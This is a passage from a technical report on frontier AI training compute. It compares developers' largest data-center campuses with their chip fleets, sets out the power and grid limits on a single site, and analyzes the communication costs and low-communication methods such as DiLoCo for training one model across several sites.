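At the end of 2025, New Carlisle held about 471,000 H100e, or 40% of Anthropic's estimated 1.19 million. Given the uncertainty in Anthropic's total, the share could be from 27% to 56%. The campus held only about 3% of the world's operational capacity.

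The next table makes the same comparison for the other leading developers, using Epoch AI's dated records of individual sites. "At most" marks sites where the developer may have had only some of the chips.

| Developer | Fleet, end of 2025 (million H100e) | Largest recorded site | Site (million H100e) | Share of fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | Colossus 1 or 2 (equal) | 0.28 | 45% |
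| Anthropic | 1.19 | New Carlisle | 0.47 | 40% |
| OpenAI | 1.74 | Fairwater Atlanta | 0.39 | At most 22% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | Temple, Texas | 0.17 | At most 17% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | New Albany, Ohio | 0.21 | At most 13% |

These shares can change within weeks. Meta's Prometheus campus had 410,000 H100e by January 18, 2026, which would have been 41% of its end-2025 fleet. The records are also incomplete. In December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they covered 46% of the world's capacity, although it had searched hardest for the largest sites.

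Site size limits a run when the developer wants to use a larger share of its fleet than its largest site holds. GPT-4.5 probably took about 30% of OpenAI's chips in mid-2024. The same share at the end of 2025 would have been about 520,000 H100e, more than OpenAI could have used at Fairwater Atlanta even if it had the whole campus. Anthropic could have put 30% of its fleet, about 360,000 H100e, on one run at New Carlisle and had chips left over there. Each of the five companies could have fit a run using 5% of its fleet on its largest site.

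The limit gets tighter when a fleet grows faster than its largest site. New Carlisle grew by a factor of 1.7 between the end of 2025 and October 2026. If Anthropic's fleet quadruples in 2026, New Carlisle's share will drop from 40% to about 17%. Abilene has grown fourfold, from 255,000 to about 1 million H100e, so its share of OpenAI's fleet would stay at about 15% if that fleet also quadrupled. A run on 30% of the company's fleet would then be too large for either campus.

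### Are sites or allocation the tighter limit?

One gigawatt can perform 5e27 FLOP in 100 days, roughly ten times what Grok 4's training run used. Colossus 2 could match Grok 4's run in about a week at 30% utilization. Even at 8.5%, the low estimate for a run that is mostly reinforcement learning, it could perform about 2e27 FLOP in 100 days, four times as much as Grok 4 used.

Sites had much less spare capacity when developers trained the largest known models. In August 2024, the largest site in Epoch AI's records had 80,000 H100e, and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on an estimated 63,000 H100s around that time. Colossus 1 had 200,000 H100e in February 2025, enough to perform Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP in about 49 days. A run three times as large would have needed almost five months on the whole campus.

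In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) used 16-bit performance to calculate that the largest site could complete more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size each month by December 2025. GPT-4 took about 2e25 FLOP to train, so this monthly total is a little less than the compute used to train Grok 4. Colossus 2 alone now has about three times the capacity that New Carlisle had in December 2025.

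For runs of known size, the share of its fleet that a developer allocates to one run is therefore a tighter limit than the size of a campus. A developer could train a model with several times as much compute as Grok 4 at just one of today's largest campuses. But developers haven't disclosed the size of their latest runs, and some may be much closer to what one campus can hold. Campus size would become the tighter limit if a company such as OpenAI tried to use a quarter or more of its fleet to train one model.

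### The record since 2019

*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Konstantin Pilz and three colleagues, has the longest record of single-site growth. They searched company announcements, existing lists and the web for systems on one contiguous campus that were large enough to train major models. They included a system if it had at least 1% of the leading system's performance when it started operating, and found about 500 from 2019 to early 2025.

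Performance at the frontier grew 2.5-fold a year (90% interval 2.4 to 2.7), based on the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they first came online. The number of chips and the performance of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year. Power grew more slowly, doubling each year, because newer chips did more work per watt. Company-owned systems grew faster than the rest, at 2.7-fold a year.

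The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. One missing system could therefore change the results for the largest systems. Epoch AI's more recent data show the single largest site growing 3.3 times a year since August 2024. Growth seems to have sped up, although the dataset's rate follows the ten leading systems over six years and Epoch AI's newer rate follows only the largest site. Pilz and colleagues estimated that Colossus 1 needed 300 MW in March 2025, including cooling. With a typical allowance for cooling, Colossus 2 now needs about 1.7 GW. Power at the largest site has therefore grown nearly threefold a year since then, instead of doubling.

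Pilz and colleagues estimated the performance the largest runs needed by dividing each run's FLOP by its length and assuming 40% utilization. On that assumption, leading company systems had ten times the performance needed. At Beam's overall utilization of 14%, the same runs would have needed almost three times as many chips, and the margin would shrink to about 3.5-fold. The performance the largest runs needed also grew slightly faster than that of the leading systems, at 3.4 times a year compared with 3.0, though the difference was not statistically significant.

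### If runs grow faster than sites

How long one campus will be enough for the largest run depends on how large current runs are. If the largest run is still the size of Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, Colossus 2 has 15 times the capacity the run needs. If the largest run has kept growing fivefold a year, it reached about 4.8e27 FLOP by late 2026, and Colossus 2 has only 1.6 times the capacity needed.

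The table shows how many years each margin would last, assuming 100-day runs at constant utilization.

| Annual growth of largest run | Annual growth of largest site | Starting from a 15-fold margin | Starting from a 1.6-fold margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3.3× | 14 years | 2.4 years |
| 5× | 3.3× | 6.5 years | 1.1 years |
| 4× | None | 2.0 years | 4 months |
| 5× | None | 1.7 years | 3 months |

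If sites stopped growing, runs that grew four- or fivefold a year would outgrow the largest site within about two years, even from the larger margin. With both still growing, it is much less certain when runs would outgrow the largest site, or whether they would at all. Allowing for errors in its site data, Epoch AI found that the largest site could be growing by a factor of anywhere from 2.3 to 5.1 a year. At the top of that range, sites would keep up with runs indefinitely.

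A developer that has filled its largest site can still train for longer. Extending a run from 100 days to 8.6 months, the economic limit discussed earlier, makes it about 2.6 times as large, but at fivefold growth a year, that covers seven months of growth. The developer can also install better chips. Epoch AI expects the next buildings at New Carlisle to use Trainium3, which would give them 39% more H100e per megawatt than the first sixteen buildings. After that, the developer has to link several sites or accept slower growth.

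A projection from late 2025 suggests that this could happen soon. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), Epoch AI calculated that, if trends held, the largest run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100e. Colossus 2 should have 1.8 million by early 2027, and Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger until the second half of that year. QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa could reach 3.5 million in November 2027, but Epoch AI lists no user for it.

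### What limits the power at one site

Finding several gigawatts of power in one place is harder than finding the same amount across a country. When Epoch AI looked for gas power plants in the eastern United States with spare capacity, the best site had about 800 MW, and 23 plants together had more than 10 GW. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility, said in 2024 that it was possible to find a site for a 1 GW data center but that finding one for 5 GW would be difficult.

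In the United States, requests for grid connections of 200 MW or more take over 55 months (about 4.6 years) to process. The large data centers that Epoch AI tracked in 2025 needed between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. A company that waited for its grid connection could therefore finish its buildings before it had power for them.

Many developers generate power on site to avoid this delay. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid power, but Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* now puts Colossus 2's on-site capacity at about 1.3 GW, mainly from gas turbines and batteries. It lists a grid connection only for Colossus 1. Some of the turbines are across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because xAI expected faster approval there.

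Larger sites could not rely on existing power plants as easily. In 2024, Epoch AI counted at least 27 American plants with more than 2.5 GW of capacity, but their owners had probably already committed much of the output under long-term contracts. When Amazon tried to take 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities wanted to limit it to 300 MW because they thought it was avoiding its share of grid costs. Recent plants of more than 3 GW took about five years to build.

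Transmission lines impose a higher limit. The strongest American corridors, with two 765-kilovolt circuits, carry about 6 to 7 GW over long distances. A 10 GW campus would need more than one such corridor, or a large power source nearby. China, India and the European Union have built high-voltage direct-current lines, some carrying more than 10 GW, so this limit partly reflects past investment.

Utilities also worry about how a 10 GW campus, which would use more power than some states, could affect the grid. Training draws a fairly steady load, but serving users and running experiments can make demand rise and fall, and the utility has to match supply to demand. It also has to pay for new lines before it knows whether the developer will still be in business when they are finished. Several smaller customers in different regions are less risky because the utility can more easily replace one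 that leaves.

Microsoft said it spread its Fairwater network across regions to get enough power, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

### The 2024 projection and current plans

In 2024, Epoch AI projected that campuses of 1 to 5 GW would be possible by 2030 and would support runs of 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP. It thought a site on one local grid was unlikely to exceed 10 GW, because that is roughly all the data-center power it expected Northern Virginia, the largest American hub, to have by 2030.

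The bottom of the projected range has arrived early. Colossus 2 could perform 1e28 FLOP in about four and a half months if one run used all of it. The largest sites planned for 2027 and 2028 would go further:

| Site | Expected completion | IT power (MW) | Million H100e | Largest 100-day run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Second quarter of 2028 | 2,263 | 4.5 | 2.3e28 |
| Meta Hyperion | 2028 | 1,632 | 3.7 | 1.9e28 |
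| Stargate Shackelford | Late 2028 | 1,400 | 3.6 | 1.9e28 |
| Colossus 2 | Early 2027 | 1,531 | 1.8 | 9.4e27 |
| New Carlisle | Early 2028 | 1,925 | 1.7 | 9.0e27 |

The Wisconsin figures come from Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*. With cooling, the site would need about 2.7 GW, a little over half of the 5 GW at the top of the 2024 range. A 300-day run on the whole campus would use about 7e28 FLOP.

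These plans may slip. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Fairwater Wisconsin to be complete by September 2027, at least six months earlier than it does now. It also expected Abilene to pass 1 GW of total power in July 2026, but its later timeline puts that in about November.

The plans for 2028 fit the long-term trend, but staying on it until 2030 would be harder. Pilz and colleagues extrapolated from their data that the leading system in June 2030 would need 9 GW and 2 million chips costing about $200 billion. To hold it, a single campus would have to grow to more than three times the planned size of Fairwater Wisconsin in about two years, and it would need more power than the strongest American transmission corridor can carry.

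Developers don't always expand a site as far as they could. OpenAI planned to enlarge Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 GW of total power but then decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Microsoft has since arranged to use an adjacent 900 MW site. OpenAI's next Texas campus, Shackelford, is 20 km from Abilene, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*. Together, the two campuses would have about 4.6 million H100e, slightly more than Fairwater Wisconsin, and a signal would travel between them in about a tenth of a millisecond.

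## Running one synchronized training run across several sites

OpenAI's Shackelford campus will be only 20 km from Abilene, but most developers have sites hundreds of kilometers apart. Whether distant sites can train one model at a useful speed depends on how often they must exchange results and how much data they send each time. In 2025, Epoch AI calculated that even in an extreme case, the hypothetical 10 GW run across 23 sites, communication would add at most five days to 100 days of training. This estimate assumes that the model can learn efficiently from very large batches of text.

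### How the sites share an update

In synchronous data parallelism, every site holds a complete copy of the model, and all the copies stay identical. Each update takes four steps:

1. The developer divides a batch of text among the sites. A site with twice as much computing capacity gets twice as much text.
2. Each site runs its text through its own copy and computes a gradient, which is a list of numbers showing how a small change to each parameter would affect the error.
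3. The sites exchange their gradients until each one has the combined gradient for the whole batch.
4. Every site uses the combined gradient to change its copy in the same way, and the next batch begins.

Distance between sites can slow the run, but apart from tiny rounding differences, the model ends up the same as if one site had processed the whole batch.

Only the third step uses the long-distance links. If every site sent its gradient to one central site, that site's links would have to carry all the traffic. A ring all-reduce avoids this by having each site exchange data only with its neighbors on a ring.

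Suppose each of four sites cuts its gradient into four pieces. In the first round, each site sends a different piece to the next site, which adds its own numbers for that piece. After three rounds, each site holds one finished piece with contributions from all four. The sites then take three more rounds to pass the finished pieces around the ring.

With M sites, each link carries 2(M − 1)/M times the size of the gradient per update. That is 1.5 times for four sites and 1.9 times for 23, so adding sites hardly increases the load on each link. Epoch AI uses a version that sends data around the ring in both directions at once, so each direction carries a little less than one full gradient per update.

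### Latency, bandwidth and critical batch size

The exchange takes time because of latency and limited bandwidth. Latency is the delay before a signal arrives, about 5 microseconds per kilometer of fiber. Bandwidth is the amount of data a link can carry per second. A developer can add bandwidth by laying more fiber, but the speed of light sets a minimum latency for any given distance.

The exchange slows training less when the chips compute for longer between exchanges. A developer can lengthen that interval by using larger batches, up to a point. The gradient from one batch is only an estimate of the best way to change the model. Adding text to the batch makes the estimate more accurate, but the benefit diminishes, and it does so sharply beyond the critical batch size. Batches far larger than that use more computing for almost the same improvement.

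Nobody has measured the critical batch size for a run as large as the 23-site design. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with batches of up to 63 million tokens, and *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), a study of Meta's training systems, puts the critical size for recent models at tens of millions. Bergsma and colleagues found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training text. Extrapolating from this, Epoch AI estimates 1.1 billion tokens per batch for a run on 2,000 trillion tokens.

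Other growth rules are possible. In 2024, Epoch AI considered a conjecture that the critical batch size grows with the cube root of the number of parameters. If a developer trained a model 100 times as large on 100 times as much text, it could use batches 10 times as large under the square-root rule, but only 4.6 times as large under the cube-root rule.

### The 23-site design

Epoch AI imagined data centers next to 23 gas power plants in the area between Illinois, Philadelphia and Georgia, connected by a 4,800 km ring of fiber. The model they train is a mixture of experts with 72 trillion parameters, of which it uses 4 trillion for each token. All of the run's 5e28 FLOP go to pretraining, which makes it a hard test of training across sites, since reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data need less communication between them.

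The time available for each update comes from the batch size:

2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion tokens per batch ≈ 1.8 million updates

100 days ÷ 1.8 million updates ≈ 4.8 seconds per update

The sites store each number in the gradient in 16 bits. They need to send about 1.15 petabits per update, where a petabit is a million billion bits:

72 trillion parameters × 16 bits ≈ 1.15 petabits

1.15 petabits ÷ 6 petabits per second ≈ 0.19 seconds

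A signal takes another 0.024 seconds to travel 4,800 km, and the switches at the 23 sites add less than 0.001 seconds. The whole exchange takes about 0.22 seconds, or 4.5% of the computing time. Even if the chips sat idle during each exchange, the run would take only four and a half days longer.

Six petabits per second (Pbps) is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but the sites could handle it. The smallest would have about 1,530 Nvidia racks, whose network ports can carry 44 Pbps in total. The links to its two neighbors would together need 12 Pbps in each direction.

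The same calculation works for other designs:

slowdown = (16 × all parameters ÷ bandwidth + latency) ÷ (6 × parameters used per token × batch size ÷ useful FLOP/s)

The slowdown is the time needed to exchange gradients divided by the time needed to compute them. A larger model increases both times, so model size has little effect on the slowdown. Adding chips shortens only the computing time, so doubling the chips at the same batch size doubles the slowdown.

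Mixture-of-experts models also make the exchange harder. The sites must exchange gradients for all 72 trillion parameters, although each token uses only 4 trillion of them. If the model had only 4 trillion parameters in total, the exchange would take about 0.035 seconds, most of it latency.

### What the network would cost

Laying fiber underground costs about $53,000 per kilometer, and enough fiber for 6 Pbps adds $6,700 per kilometer. A 4,800 km network would therefore cost about $290 million, or $410 million with switches. Epoch AI estimates that the data centers would cost $90 billion and the racks of chips another $150 billion, so the network would add less than 0.2% to the total cost.

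The $410 million leaves out some expensive equipment. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) explains that long-distance links also need amplifiers every 60 to 100 km and transponders, which prepare data for transmission over the fiber. At 800 gigabits per second per channel, a 6 Pbps link needs 7,500 channels with a transponder at each end. The whole ring would need about 345,000 transponders. If each cost $10,000, a round number chosen for illustration, they would add $3.5 billion, which is more than eight times the original estimate but less than 1.5% of the cost of the sites and chips.

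Cost is therefore unlikely to stop a developer from building the network. Permits to lay fiber across several states could be a bigger problem. Patel and colleagues note that many American roads, railways and power lines already have fiber alongside them, often with unused capacity, which could reduce digging.

### Which assumptions could break the design

The table changes one or two assumptions at a time. With no overlap, the chips wait during the whole exchange. With perfect overlap, they keep computing during the exchange, and the run slows down only if the exchange takes longer than the computing.

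| Change to the design | Computing per update | Exchange per update | Days added, no overlap | Days added, perfect overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 s | 0.22 s | 4.5 | 0 |
| Ring of 11,000 km | 4.8 s | 0.25 s | 5 | 0 |
| Bandwidth of 1 Pbps | 4.8 s | 1.18 s | 25 | 0 |
| Bandwidth of 0.2 Pbps | 4.8 s | 5.8 s | 122 | 22 |
| Batch of 300 million tokens | 1.3 s | 0.22 s | 17 | 0 |
| Batch of 60 million tokens | 0.26 s | 0.22 s | 83 | 0 |
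| Batch of 60 million tokens and 1 Pbps | 0.26 s | 1.18 s | 450 | 350 |
| Same amount of text for every site | 6.8 s | 0.22 s | 47 | 42 |

Distance has little effect on training time. A ring more than twice as long adds less than a day. Lower bandwidth has a larger effect, but the developer can increase bandwidth by paying for more fiber and equipment.

A small critical batch size is much harder to deal with. If the limit is 60 million tokens, each update takes only 0.26 seconds to compute, and the sites have to exchange gradients 33 million times. Without overlapping communication and computation, each exchange could take at most 13 milliseconds to keep the slowdown within 5%, but light takes 24 milliseconds to go around the ring, so no amount of bandwidth would be enough.

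The problem is less severe with fewer chips. If the same model trained on 2 GW instead of 10, a batch of 60 million tokens would take 1.3 seconds, and the exchange would add about 17% to that time without overlap. A developer could therefore join a few sites with today's batch sizes and still have trouble with a much larger network.

Batch size also explains a disagreement about latency. Patel and colleagues thought the 43-millisecond round trip between the US coasts would be hard to overcome in synchronous training. That delay is 17% of an update that takes 0.26 seconds to compute, but less than 1% of one that takes 4.8 seconds.

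Overlapping communication with computing makes small batches easier to handle, and developers already do it. The chips compute gradients one layer at a time, starting from the model's last layer, and can send each layer's gradient while they compute the next. Li and colleagues report that in Meta's system, only the first layer's communication has no computing to overlap with. But overlap is never perfect in practice, and with batches of 60 million tokens it would have to hide an exchange that takes almost as long as the computing.

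Differences in site size cause delays only if the developer ignores them. The 23 sites range from 307 to 779 MW. If each received the same amount of text, the smallest would take 42% longer than an average site, and all the others would have to wait for it. Dividing the text in proportion to capacity avoids this delay, as long as each site's contribution to the combined gradient has the right weight.

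Very small sites would be a different problem, because each link carries almost a full gradient however little text the site processes. A site of about 80 MW would need all its racks' network capacity just for its two 6 Pbps links. Adding many small sites to the ring would therefore require changing how they communicate.

### Lost data and faults

Epoch AI assumes that the links are almost error-free, so the sites need to resend about one packet of data per update, which adds about a millisecond. Real networks can lose far more packets. Li and colleagues found that Meta's links between regions lost packets more than 20 times as often as links inside a building.

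In a simulated 100,000-GPU training job, raising the delay on the links between buildings from 50 to 1,000 microseconds made each update take 7% longer when no packets were lost, but 30% longer when the network lost 0.02% of them. A 1,000-microsecond delay corresponds to about 200 km of fiber, close to the average distance between neighboring sites in the 23-site design. At a 0.02% loss rate with 4-kilobyte packets, each link in that design would lose around 7 million packets per update.

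A 30% slowdown would add a month to the 23-site run. The simulated job used a different model, and the simulated network resent every packet that followed a lost one, which is wasteful over long distances. The study recommends sending some redundant data so that the receiving site can rebuild lost packets without a resend. Packet loss seems solvable, but it could easily add more time than the distance itself.

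It can also be hard to use all the bandwidth of a long link. One network card that the study describes can track only 512 packets in transit per connection when it spreads them over several routes. With a delay of 1,000 microseconds, this limits each connection to 16 gigabits per second. The developer has to open many connections at once to fill a fast link.

Chip failures are a problem for any large synchronous run because every chip has to finish its work before the model can be updated. Patel and colleagues warn that one chip running 10% slow can slow the whole run by 10%. They describe a run at ByteDance in which utilization fell from 40% to 30% as more chips slowed down, until engineers removed the slow chips and restarted the run. Splitting the chips among 23 sites doesn't make individual chips fail more often, but it adds 23 long links that can also fail.

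Reflection AI's Beam took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90% of its normal speed after a restart. If each link failure stopped the 23-site run for that long, and every link failed once in 100 days, the run would lose about 0.5% of its time. With one failure per link every 10 days, it would lose more than 5%, about as much time as exchanging gradients takes. These failure rates are illustrative, and a system that could route data around a broken link would lose less.

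### The 2024 calculation

In 2024, Epoch AI asked how large a run could be if communication between sites were the only limit. It assumed a 300-day run, batches of 60 million tokens, 20 training tokens per parameter, and an 11,000 km ring connecting the main American data-center hubs.

It started with a single 51.2 terabit-per-second (Tbps) switch at each site, or about 0.05 Pbps. Exchanging 8-bit gradients for a model with 16 trillion parameters would take about 5 seconds, and latency would add 0.11 seconds. In 300 days, the sites could complete about 5 million updates and train on roughly 300 trillion tokens, using about 3e28 FLOP.

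The limit follows a simple rule if latency is small enough to ignore. A standard ring all-reduce sends each 8-bit gradient twice, or 16 bits per parameter. For a model with N parameters, the number of updates is therefore time × bandwidth ÷ 16N. Multiplying this by the batch size gives the number of training tokens, which must equal 20N. At six FLOP per parameter per token, the largest run is

run size = 0.375 × time × bandwidth × batch size

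Doubling any of the three factors doubles the largest possible run, so the small batch contributes as much to the 3e28 limit as the single switch does. If critical batch size follows the square-root rule, the same switch could support a run more than ten times as large.

The 2025 design uses over 100 times as much bandwidth as the 2024 limit for a run of similar size, partly because it allows less time for communication. The 2024 limit lets communication take up all 300 days of the run, while the 2025 design lets it add only about 5 days to a 100-day run. The 2025 design's mixture-of-experts model also has far more gradients to exchange. With one 51.2 Tbps switch per link, the 2025 run would take about 575 days if communication and computation did not overlap.

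A developer can install many switches at each site. Epoch AI thought 8 to 32 per connection were feasible and expected each switch to become several times faster by 2030. That would give a bandwidth of 4 to 20 Pbps, enough for runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP. Epoch AI concluded that finding enough power would be harder than building the network.

### What large developers have done

Google reported that it trained Gemini Ultra on chips in several data centers, but it didn't say how far apart they were. For Gemini 2.5, Epoch AI says Google used data parallelism across several nearby buildings. It guesses that there were two to four buildings, possibly all on the New Albany campus in Ohio, with a total power of 20 to 200 MW. These runs show that a leading developer can train synchronously across buildings, but they provide little evidence about training across regions.

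Google also has campuses close enough to use for a single training run. Patel and colleagues describe three sites around Council Bluffs, Iowa, about 15 miles apart, and a fourth about 50 miles away. They report that Google's software can divide a synchronous run among campuses in the same region. In 2024, they expected the four sites to reach a total of about 1 GW by 2026.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) lists GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as other models that were trained across more than one data center. The distances between those data centers aren't public either. The estimated 63,000 H100s that trained GPT-4.5 would have needed only about 90 MW of IT power, so OpenAI apparently combined data centers long before it reached the power limits of a single site.

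Meta has published the most detail. It trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building, then used more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings for Llama 4. According to Li and colleagues, Meta used data parallelism between buildings and restricted methods that need more communication to single buildings. About 11% of network traffic crossed between buildings, and 99% of those messages arrived within 85 microseconds. Light travels about 17 km through fiber in that time, so the buildings were probably no more than 17 km apart.

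To study longer distances, the researchers connected small groups of GPUs with spools of up to 500 km of fiber. They compared data parallelism with pipeline parallelism, in which each site holds some of the model's layers and passes intermediate results to the next site. When the link between sites was very slow, data parallelism was 28% faster for a model that used all its parameters for every token. For a mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts, pipeline parallelism was 49% faster, because its traffic doesn't grow with the number of experts. The model in the 23-site design might therefore train faster with pipeline parallelism, although latency and packet loss affect it more.

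The best public long-distance test comes from Nvidia. It trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago. It then split the same number of GPUs evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The two sites reached more than 96% of the single site's speed, and utilization fell from 51% to 49%.

Nvidia used a hierarchical all-reduce to limit traffic on the long link. The GPUs at each site first combined their gradients, with each GPU keeping the total for only part of the model. They then exchanged those totals with the other site and shared the results within each site. The software also sent the data in chunks while the GPUs kept computing.

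The test is good evidence that 1,000 km doesn't have to slow synchronous training much. But it involved only two sites and about 3,000 GPUs, while the 23-site design would have 3.7 million. Nvidia measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds, about twice what light would need in a straight fiber. If real routes also doubled the latency of the 23-site ring, the run would take only half a day longer.

Microsoft has built a much larger network. Its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to GeekWire. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the company has deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber and that the sites can work together on a single training job. It doesn't name a model trained across both sites.

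A network between sites is useful even without a synchronized training run. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes moving pretraining, reinforcement learning, synthetic data generation and other work between sites to keep more GPUs busy. A dedicated link between two campuses therefore does not prove that a developer uses them for one synchronized run.

Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said of the need to train across regions that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". Microsoft was OpenAI's main cloud provider when OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, so his remark is weak evidence that the model's data centers were in one region.

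In May 2026, Li and colleagues still described training across distant regions as Meta's next step. Public evidence supports frontier runs across nearby buildings and a successful small test over 1,000 km, but it doesn't confirm a frontier run across distant regions. One may have happened without being reported, since developers rarely disclose where they train their models.

### Reasons to spread a run, and reasons not to

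The main reason to use several sites is to get more power sooner than one location can provide. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the American grid could supply another 76 GW to data centers if those data centers reduced their use for about 22 hours a year, when demand is highest. This capacity is spread across the country, so using a lot of it for one run would require many sites.

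Reducing power at one site could hold up all the others. During a 100-day run, each site would be down for about 6 of the 22 hours. If the 23 sites had to shut down at different times and the whole run stopped each time, it would lose almost 6 of its 100 days. If the developer instead moved each site's text to the others while it was down, the loss would be only about 0.25%. Flexible scheduling is therefore important for a run across many sites, even though each site is down for only a few hours.

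Using several sites also lets a developer keep expanding after one campus is full, and combine new chips with older ones elsewhere. The extra computing can far outweigh the time lost to communication. In 100 days, a run using all of Abilene could perform 5.2e27 FLOP, and one using all of Fairwater Atlanta could perform 3.9e27. A run across both sites with a 5% slowdown could perform about 8.7e27, or two thirds more than Abilene alone. OpenAI would need full use of both sites and a fast enough link between them.

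Training across several sites, however, takes extra engineering work, adds points of failure and carries the risk that a future training method will need constant communication. A developer whose largest campus can already hold the run has no reason to accept these drawbacks. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build campuses of several gigawatts before they train across distant sites, and to prefer many sites mainly for runs above 10 GW. Even then, it expects individual sites to range from hundreds of megawatts to a few gigawatts.

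Several campuses are due to exceed 1 GW by 2028, which fits this forecast. But Google, OpenAI and Meta combined data centers when their runs needed far less than 10 GW, because the chips they wanted to use were not all in one place. A developer with several large campuses could do the same whenever it wants a run too large for any one of them, especially if it has already paid for the fiber.

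## Training with little communication between sites, and reinforcement learning

The 23 sites in Epoch AI's design would exchange gradients about 1.8 million times in 100 days. Low-communication training reduces the number of exchanges by letting each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. The copies diverge between exchanges, so the finished model differs from one produced by ordinary synchronous training and can be slightly worse. Reinforcement learning needs even less communication between sites, because most of its chips only generate rollouts.

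### How DiLoCo works

Many recent methods build on DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted it from federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without sharing their data. Each round has four steps:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model, whose parameters are θ.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own text for H steps without contacting the others.
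3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from θ. The sites average these differences to get the outer gradient, Δ.
4. An outer optimizer uses Δ to update θ, and every site continues from the new version.

With M sites, where θₘ stands for the parameters at site m after its H steps:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

new θ = OuterOpt(θ, Δ)

Suppose one parameter starts at 10 and, after 500 steps, has reached 8 at one site and 9 at the other. The differences are 2 and 1, so their average, Δ, is 1.5. Subtracting Δ from 10 gives 8.5, the plain average of the two sites' values. Plain averaging performed poorly in the researchers' tests, so DiLoCo's outer optimizer adds momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. If the parameter had been falling in those rounds too, momentum could take it below 8.5.

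The table shows the saving in traffic for a model with 1 trillion parameters, which takes up 2 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits per parameter. It assumes 100,000 training steps of 4 seconds each and counts one copy of the model per exchange.

| | Exchange every step | Exchange every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Number of exchanges | 100,000 | 200 |
| Data sent by each site | 200,000 TB | 400 TB |
| Average bandwidth | 4,000 Gbps | 8 Gbps |

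The average understates the bandwidth needed, because each site sends all 2 TB at once. On an 8 Gbps link that would take 2,000 seconds, as long as the 500 steps before it, so the chips would be idle half the time. Keeping the wait to 1% of the training time would require 800 Gbps.

### Tests from 2023 to 2025

Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on models with 60 million to 400 million parameters. In the main test, eight workers, each representing a site, started with a 150-million-parameter model that had already had 24,000 steps of ordinary training. They trained it for another 64,000 steps and exchanged results every 500 steps. The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens that remain plausible as the next one, so lower is better.

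| Method | Computing | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Eight workers, exchange every step | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| Eight workers, DiLoCo | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One worker, eight times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

Given the same amount of computation and time, DiLoCo beat ordinary synchronous training. But the researchers tuned only the outer optimizer, so a better-tuned synchronous run might have done as well. Training one copy for eight times as many steps gave the best model but took eight times as long.

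Less frequent exchanges made the model worse. Going from one every 50 steps to one every 1,000 raised perplexity by 2.9%. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reported a larger increase in a small separate test. With an exchange every 512 steps, DiLoCo's perplexity was 36.4 for two workers and 36.0 for four, compared with 34.1 for ordinary training.

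Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, reduced the bursts of traffic. Their sites exchange a few layers of the model at a time, keep training while the data is in transit, and send each number in only 4 bits. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens with two workers, which exchanged 11 TB, compared with 4,418 TB for ordinary training. Both models reached a loss (average prediction error) of 2.45. Exchanging every 100 steps cut the traffic by a factor of 100, and using 4-bit numbers cut it by a further factor of 4. On a 1 Gbps link, the run would take about 9 hours instead of 1,097.

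The model trained with Streaming DiLoCo did slightly better than the other model on two tests of reasoning and about two percentage points worse on a third. DiLoCo needs two thirds more memory than ordinary training to store the outer optimizer's data, although the streaming version can keep most of that data off the AI chips.

Neither paper established what happens as model size and the number of sites increase. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, trained models at seven sizes from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with up to eight sites, then checked their predictions at 4 billion and 10 billion. The sites exchanged results every 30 steps. The table gives the change in loss compared with ordinary training on the same amount of text, so a negative number means DiLoCo did better.

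| Parameters | Two sites | Four sites | Eight sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not reported |

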